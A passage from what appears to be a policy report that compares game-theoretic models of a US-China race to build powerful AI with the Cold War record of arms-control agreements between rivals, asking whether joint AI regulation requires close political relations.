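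The risk can also be lowered without reducing enmity. In the same example, it depends only on the ratio of enmity, e, to μ, so doubling μ lowers the risk exactly as much as halving e. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much about μ, but suggested steering research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains little. The number of teams also matters. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to four raises the risk from zero to 50 percent. Even if two governments are friendly, fierce competition between their companies could still make a race dangerous.

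These figures all describe a race without an agreement, so they don't show whether rivals can regulate AI together. But the payoffs do indicate who would benefit from an agreement. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and know neither their own capability nor each other's, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance that its victory is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.5. At an enmity of 0.5, the teams already take every precaution, so a treaty would add nothing. This fits Gray's remark that friendly states don't need arms control, but it also gives enemies a strong reason to want arms control.

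When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the team that is behind expects to gain nothing from either the race or a safety treaty, since under the treaty the leader would win safely. It would sign only if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes such a bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement.

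### Luck, secrecy and two kinds of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information could make a race more dangerous. But in their own figures, at an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this holds under a much wider range of conditions when luck plays a part.

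In the original model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead gave state 1 a winning chance of

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k is a state's score and m is how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, it turns into the race of 2013. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to bring victory.

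When rival states learn how close they are in a race, they compete less if the gap is large and cut corners to win if it is small. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous because a state that fears it is behind will take risks to catch up.

They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", but gave Washington no way to check. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. For AI, this suggests that openness between Washington and Beijing is most useful while the outcome is still uncertain. Near the end of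 the race, if it has one, proof that the two countries were almost even could lead them to speed up.

Enmity lowers safety in every version of this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because two states are old rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would hurt a state no matter who won. Bitter rivals developing a slightly better fighter jet have low enmity in this sense, because neither loses much by coming second. Political alignment affects only the rivalry. If advanced AI would give its owner overwhelming power, a friendlier United States and China would still have some enmity. Even that is serious in a highly decisive race, because the danger rises steeply while enmity is still low.

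Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States accepted the dangers of developing the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and presume that it would have been more careful if its competitor had been Britain. This is plausible, but they also cite the observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Once a large program is under way, it may not slow down just because the rival is no longer a threat.

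### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Many arguments for racing assume that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back is then worthless unless someone enforces it. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other will race. Each side therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, but has no wish to cheat if it does.

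*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that pauses for safety loses capability and therefore security, so both countries race. The paper attributes this to rivalry, but a pause lowers a country's own capability by the same amount whatever ψ is, so even countries with no rivalry would race under this formula. They would race because the formula counts capability and leaves out the harm of an accident.

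A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the accident back in. Say that winning the race safely is worth 1, a lasting mutual pause is worth 0, and doom costs d. If p is the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes doom, a side that races while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p) − pd. It prefers to pause as well when

p > 1/(1 + d).

p has to exceed 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. This condition doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival, because a side that is sure its rival will pause has no fear of losing. Two countries' dislike of each other, however strong, therefore can't by itself turn this trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

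Hostility affects how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose p is 20 percent and d is 9. Under the post's payoffs, the country must be at least 44 percent sure if losing is as bad as winning is good, 62 percent if losing is three times as bad, and 29 percent if losing does no harm. Two hostile countries can therefore show as much restraint as two friendly ones if something else, such as inspection, gives them the extra confidence.

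Other researchers have arrived at a trust game through different reasoning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually support racing, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that a race would itself threaten survival, through war or loss of control, so rational states should prefer to cooperate. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND research institute, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled two countries developing AI that could replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. They found that cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think haste would harm them more than being first would benefit them, though they may still race. The model also assumes that exactly one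 country will succeed, so cooperation in its basic version means developing such AI more carefully, not forgoing it.

### Four worlds, and trust decides in one

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to locate the boundary between these games. In its model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

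The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely. It ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects hostility, how quickly victory turns into military power, and how much of the benefit reaches the loser. C is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. In the enmity model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues let C be much larger, which makes a stable pause possible.

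A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1.

A state whose rival races will pause anyway if

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures how much a state gains by racing while the other pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable. Depending on which of these conditions the two states meet, they are in one of four "worlds":

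- In Safe Harmony, the catastrophe is so costly that both pause. The only stable outcome is a pause, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.
- In Preemption, both race, because the catastrophe worries them less than the rival's victory.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses, and the state that is behind races to catch up. It would do so even if it trusted the leader completely.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

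Trust determines the outcome only in the last of these, because it is the only one in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the two states are equally capable, the formulas give the following boundaries.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Trust decides if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
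| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

Better relations would lower W, and the second row shows the effect of a fall from 1 to 0.7. If C is 1.2, the fall makes a mutual pause possible. If C is 3, a pause was already possible, and the two states still need to trust each other. If C is 7, they no longer need that trust. Political alignment is therefore decisive for some values of C and makes little difference for others. Greater uncertainty about the technology can matter more than better relations, as the last row shows, because a state is less tempted to sprint toward something that may not exist.

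How evenly matched the two states are also matters. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3, but one state is far enough ahead to win about 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice. The states are then in Subversion, and no amount of trust would stop the state that is behind. Lowering W to 0.7 would stop it, because that state would have less to fear from losing. In this case, a friendlier relationship helps by lowering the stakes rather than by building trust.

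Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see C as high. Their evidence is open letters, polls showing public concern, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the West, and it is weak support for a claim about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. The model doesn't depend on their reading of the trend, and readers who think leaders put C at 1 can use the same table to conclude that a pause is hopeless for now unless W falls or uncertainty grows.

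### Restraint without friendship

States in a real race can watch each other and change speed, rather than choosing only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' full speed and doesn't depend on what they do. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

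A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced from the point where safety is just keeping up:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves. Both firms would be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.
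- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint can still sustain itself, but a permanent race can't. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The firms in this model are purely selfish and sign no agreement. They hold back because a disaster would cost them their future profits and, in the middle region, because each knows that the other would respond to racing by racing too, a little like nuclear deterrence.

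The closest parameter to hostility in this model is β, the harm that one firm's progress does to the other, and its effect is the opposite of what the enmity model would suggest. If the hazard is constant once AI is ahead of safety, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first boundary from 0.5 to 0.25, so restraint becomes possible at a lower level of risk. When two rivals advance together, their gains largely cancel, and the more they cancel, the less the rivals lose by slowing down together. Arms races have the same property, which gives enemies an extra reason to stop. But β measures lost business, and a government that wants to dominate its rival might not behave like a profit-seeking firm.

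Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In one version, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's advances become visible only after a delay, when it releases a model. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. At low risk, restraint fails however short the delay is. At intermediate risk, restraint holds only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, restraint can hold with any delay, although with a delay a race can also sustain itself.

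Rivals who fear AI more can sustain restraint even if they take longer to learn of cheating. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard beyond the safety line, they can tolerate a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 if it is 0.9. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed needs to add one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the firms, another form of verification, could shorten the delay.

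The paper is about firms and mentions only in a footnote that its results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. Applying them to states takes some care, because a government could keep a military system secret for years, whereas firms can see most of what a competitor sells. The three regions also show only what selfish rivals could sustain, and the rivals may not reach it.

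### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

A model first circulated in December 2025 leads to the opposite conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The AI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

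leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A state deploys first if leading is better than following. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the state deploys whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100, each state will deploy once the AI is worth more than 1.25, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 26.25. Tan calls the range between these numbers the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of this range to 251.25, but the states still deploy at 1.25, so a greater danger makes the potential mistake larger without making either state more cautious.

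This contradicts Roussel and colleagues' finding that states always pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough, at least when the rivals are equal. The results differ because Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy the same system at the same risk. Waiting then can't prevent a catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect the choice. In the other models, the rival may wait too, so holding back can reduce the danger.

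Adding this possibility to Tan's payoffs shows how much depends on it. Let q be the chance that the rival also waits, in which case nothing happens and both get zero. The state now deploys only if

V > (I + q(1 − π)D)/π.

The prospect of catastrophe deters a state to the extent that the state thinks its own restraint could help avoid it. At q = 0, the result is the same as Tan's. With the numbers above, a q of 0.1 triples the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75, and a q of 0.5 raises it to 13.75. At q = 1, the suicide region disappears.

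Tan defends this difference from the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to race, while Tan describes a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. That is a fair description of the last days before a deployment, but a poor one of a contest that lasts years, in which each government can see and respond to what the other does. Tan partly accepts this, since he expects reliable monitoring to calm the race early on and fears a sprint at the end.

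Distrust can make the race worse in his model. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the disaster terms no longer cancel. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected harm by 10, which is ten times the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying first. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Governments could weaken this motive by convincing each other that their safety methods are sound, which depends more on technical exchange than on friendly relations.

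Tan proposes two remedies, meant to work together. The first is private liability, under which a state would post a large sum before deploying its AI and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so no matching cost to the follower cancels it out. The second is to share the prize. If the follower is sure of half the benefits, neither state has a reason to deploy first, and the suicide region disappears. Close allies might expect to share in each other's success without a contract, but rivals would need a treaty, and Tan suggests one that redistributes the winner's gains. However, a state with overwhelming power could refuse to pay, so the promise is least credible in the winner-takes-all race it is meant to fix.

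### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured e, W or β for the United States and China. The 2026 summits may have lowered enmity from 0.9 to 0.8, or not at all, and there is no reason to equate détente with the 0.5 in the worked example. Under given assumptions, the models can show whether a change in hostility raises or lowers the risk, but not how friendly the two countries would have to be.

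Most of these models also treat a state as a single decision-maker with clear goals. Roussel and colleagues cite the American presidency as a problem for this assumption, because a party that faces an election every four years may reject a pause that would benefit the country over twenty. Most of the models also assume that both states see the same cost of catastrophe, C. If China put C at 5 and the United States put it at 1, China would seek assurances while the United States would prefer to race. Better relations would then help only if they changed American views of the danger or made losing the race matter less.

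Nearly all the models assume that the race has a finish line and a winner with a large advantage. If AI instead improves in many small steps that others soon copy, the winner's advantage is small and competitors have much less reason to cut corners, whatever their political relations.

All of these models fix hostility from the start, so two states can't become friendlier by keeping an agreement, or more hostile by catching each other cheating. This is the most serious limitation for testing the claim about alignment, because the models can't show whether relations have to improve before rivals accept limits or whether accepting limits helps improve relations. Only the record of states that negotiated with their enemies can provide evidence on that.

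## Agreements between rivals: the Cold War record

For more than four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for a war that could have destroyed them both. During that time, they also agreed on rules for nuclear tests, missiles, biological weapons and the conduct of their navies. They did so without being allies, so joint regulation does not strictly require an alliance.

The table lists the main agreements, along with New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The times run from the start of formal talks, except those for the hotline and the Biological Weapons Convention, which run from the first separate proposal for each.

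| Agreement | Relations at the time | Time to agree | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Thaw after the Cuban missile crisis | 6 months | None needed | In use for decades |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The same thaw | Almost 5 years | Detection from a distance | Neither superpower tested above ground again |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Rivalry, with war in Vietnam | 3 years | International inspectors in states without the bomb | In force, with four nuclear-armed states outside it |
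| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Détente, with war in Vietnam | 7 months | Yearly meetings of the two navies | Meetings still took place in 2018 |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Détente, with war in Vietnam | 2.5 years | Satellites | SALT I ran out in 1977; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Détente, with war in Vietnam | Almost 4 years | None | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
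| INF Treaty, 1987 | Fast improvement | 6 years, with a long break | Inspectors and satellites | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the US left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | A deliberate "reset" | 1 year | Inspectors and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. That December, the United States proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and negotiators signed the agreement the following June. According to the American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), both governments had suggested better communications between leaders earlier in 1962, but the Soviet Union had offered them only as part of a plan for general disarmament. After the crisis, it accepted the direct line without the broader plan.

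The hotline was a pair of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government maintained the part on its own territory. Washington saw no need to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line, so there is a precedent for the vagueness of the US-China incident channel. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments later modernized the line three times, including in 1984, when relations were very poor.

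The Partial Test Ban Treaty took far longer, mainly because of inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the talks through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five. The rival scientists could agree on the technical question, but they left open who would work at the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection.

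Governments spent the next four years on those questions. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and under President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept 2 or 3 at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying.

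Political shocks also set back the negotiations. By the spring of 1960 the two sides had narrowed their differences, and a summit in Paris might have settled the rest. That chance ended when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. A voluntary halt in testing, begun in 1958, lasted another sixteen months without a treaty or inspectors, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961 during the crisis over West Berlin.

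Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy revived the test ban talks in June 1963, almost five years after they began. Negotiators then gave up on banning underground tests, so on-site inspections were no longer needed, and they finished after 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban allowed them to become routine and the arms race to continue. A rule that covers only activity outsiders can observe may push that activity out of sight. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centers would run the same risk.

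Kennedy also had China in mind. It was close to building its own bomb, and his advisers hoped a treaty would pressure Beijing or at least isolate it. The American negotiator even sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev didn't respond. As relative-gains theory would predict, the two rivals found it easier to cooperate when part of the benefit came at a third country's expense.

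### Bargains during the Vietnam War

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and bars the nuclear powers from transferring them to others. More American soldiers died in Vietnam that year than in any other, many of them killed by Soviet-supplied weapons.

The hardest issue to settle was West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO nuclear force, and the Soviet Union feared that it would bring the Germans closer to a bomb of their own. In *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the American defense analyst Timothy McDonnell reconstructs the bargain that settled this dispute between 1964 and 1966. The two sides preserved existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability. McDonnell compares this success with two failures and concludes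 that rivals cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects the deal to shift the balance of power between them, both think years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. Friendship is not one of these conditions, although three cases from a single rivalry can't rule it out as a fourth.

The disarmament committee in Geneva worked mainly on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty from July 1965 to April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that, near the end of the negotiations, American officials warned that a country could legally come close to building a bomb under the treaty and then withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

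Seven weeks after the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. President Johnson called off an announcement of talks on limiting missiles, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until the following March. The invasion delayed both efforts but didn't end either.

The missile talks opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, because a side that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. Each superpower counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the satellites watching it. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points out that President Nixon was fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam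 at the time. He had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbor less than three weeks before he signed the agreements, but the Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow.

At the same summit, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years and sometimes collided. The United States suggested talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted two years later. The negotiators then needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs negotiating away from political attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and reports incidents through naval attachés, and the two meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

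The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 seriously tested the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement. The following April, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking its rules six times in eight days around one American ship, the *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing the yearly review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was where the navy should seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined to attend extravagant social events outside the city. This annoyed its hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

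In 1983, the American navy secretary said that when his side complained at these meetings about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped", and that his own forces had changed some of theirs in return. The agreement didn't end confrontation. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart (2018). Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. That may be enough, since the agreement was meant to stop a collision from starting a war.

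### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had given up its program in 1969, so it lost little by signing, and many officials doubted that these weapons were useful in war.

Within about two years the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while secretly developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. It came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) lists limits on biological weapons among the interests that the superpowers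 shared. They shared that interest on paper, but the largest violation of any treaty in the table began when relations were at their friendliest in a generation, so détente did not remove the need for inspection.

The ban on biological weapons is the most worrying precedent for AI. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and a data center training a banned model may likewise look like one training a permitted model. A country that complies with an unverified ban could end up worse off than with no ban, because its government would stop preparing for the danger.

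The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed far more inspection than Khrushchev had been willing to accept when he refused more than three visits a year. Talks began in 1981, but the Soviet side walked out two years later, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under each other's inspection. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

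Scientists helped make this openness possible. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In 1986, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the Soviet test site. In the two governments' Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

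Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping advance arms control "despite intense rivalry", though by 1988 the rivalry was fading. The experiment is still a useful model because the two sides tested the instruments together before either had to rely on them. Washington and Beijing could do the same with devices that measure how a data center uses its chips, without either having to accept a limit first.

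### Sharing the locks

In the most surprising case, one rival helped the other without a treaty. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. A Soviet weapon without such a lock endangered the United States because a rogue officer or a thief could have used it to start a war.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined what happened next in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of when nuclear states help their rivals secure their weapons. The United States let the Soviet Union know about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in Michigan, expecting Moscow to take note. Washington did not hand over any hardware, but Soviet engineers could work out the rest from the basic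 idea.

In the 1990s, China sought American help with such locks, and Washington refused. By most measures the United States and China were on better terms then than the superpowers had been in 1962, so political relations don't explain the difference well. Ding attributes it to the technology. Modern locks are part of a weapon's inner design, so teaching a rival to build them requires long, close contact between experts and may give away secrets about the weapon. Russian and American weapons scientists were used to such contact from the Joint Verification Experiment, while Chinese and American scientists had barely begun to work together. Fear may also have played a part, since the Soviet arsenal threatened the United States far more than China's did.

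RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. The United States might again have its own reasons to want a safer competitor, but it should avoid making Chinese AI more capable. RAND therefore considers technical cooperation riskier than work on incident reporting and risk management procedures. It also stresses that relationships between experts make later cooperation possible. The two countries have let some of these contacts decay. In 2016, they opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on the subject. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently at the center in July 2026.

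The Soviet case suggests that safety methods are easiest to share when they take only a few sentences to explain, such as a rule that a second person must approve any copying of model weights. A technique that works only with the details of how a company trains its models would be harder to share.

### The case for putting politics first

Gray's followers explain the same dates entirely by politics, and their case is strong. The nuclear treaties cluster in a few periods: the thaw of 1963, the détente around 1972, the end of the Cold War, and the brief "reset" in US-Russian relations around 2010. The superpowers signed SALT II in June 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside, and it never took legal effect. They signed no other major treaty on nuclear arms until December 1987.

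The history of Open Skies supports this view better than any count of treaties. On July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. McDonnell records that the Soviet Union had definitively rejected the plan by August 4. In 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, Russia, the United States and some two dozen other countries signed the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for much the same thing. Politics had changed far more than the idea had in those 37 years. But satellites were by then photographing the same territory, so the flights revealed less new information. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, the treaty also let the observed country inspect the aircraft in advance or supply its own. Better relations were probably the larger cause of the agreement, but satellites and these safeguards also helped.

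The two agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, the worst crisis of the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing of the hotline "no coincidence". If rivals regulate only after such a crisis, AI regulation could come too late, because the first loss of control over a very powerful system might leave nobody able to negotiate. Other crises set negotiations back, including the U-2 affair and the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The Cuban crisis may have been different because it frightened both sides about the same thing, while the others gave one side a reason to be angry with the other.

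Agreements and talks have also broken down as relations worsened. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and left the Open Skies Treaty a year later. It broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined a second meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

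This record is good evidence that relations matter, but much weaker evidence that they have to be close. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. Seventeen months later, in October 1973, American forces went on nuclear alert for fear that Soviet troops would intervene in the Middle East. If that relationship counts as political alignment, the United States and China may already be aligned enough for joint AI regulation. The link between better relations and treaties is also somewhat circular, since historians call the early 1970s a period of détente partly because of the treaties.

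The order of events doesn't always support Gray either. In 1963, relations improved over a few weeks, through a speech and some private letters, while the leaders were trying to get a test ban. Burr and Montford note that the treaty then suggested the possibility of a new era between the superpowers. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty during a period of unusual warmth toward Moscow, shortly after Russia offered help against the terrorists behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Washington wanted missile defenses and thought a friendlier Russia made the treaty less necessary.

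These cases indicate that rivals do not need an alliance for any of the first four levels of joint regulation. Level 4 may still require good or quickly improving relations, since every treaty that let the two rivals' inspectors into each other's military sites dates from such a period. Limits that satellites could check needed only a rough détente, and the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement kept working through the worst years of the 1980s.

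Attempts at level 5, a common regulator or laboratory, mostly failed. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have taken control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. In 1972, however, the superpowers helped found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a joint research institute near Vienna that still exists. According to The National Interest, theft and espionage never became major problems there because it did no secret work. A joint frontier AI laboratory could hardly avoid secret work, so theft and espionage would be a greater risk.

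### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The world's two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

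The treaty broke down in stages, for different reasons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Up to this point, the case is consistent with Gray's view.

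Hostility ended the inspections, but the two countries stayed within the treaty's numerical limits for its three remaining years, during the worst European war since 1945. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, notes their compliance in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, and adds that American intelligence can tell whether Russia is keeping its promises.

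New START expired just as contacts between the United States and Russia were improving. That same day, the two governments agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered. American officials no longer wanted a treaty that left out China, and China refused to join, saying its forces were not on the same level as America's. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

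On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their "peace declaration" would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In this report's terms, the three countries have gone back to levels 1 and 2.

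The superpowers agreed on nuclear limits once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China has never accepted a negotiated cap on its nuclear arsenal and has traditionally held that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. It might take the same position on AI, where it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement in Shenzhen left out the usual demand for prior cuts, which may signal flexibility or just courtesy to his guests.

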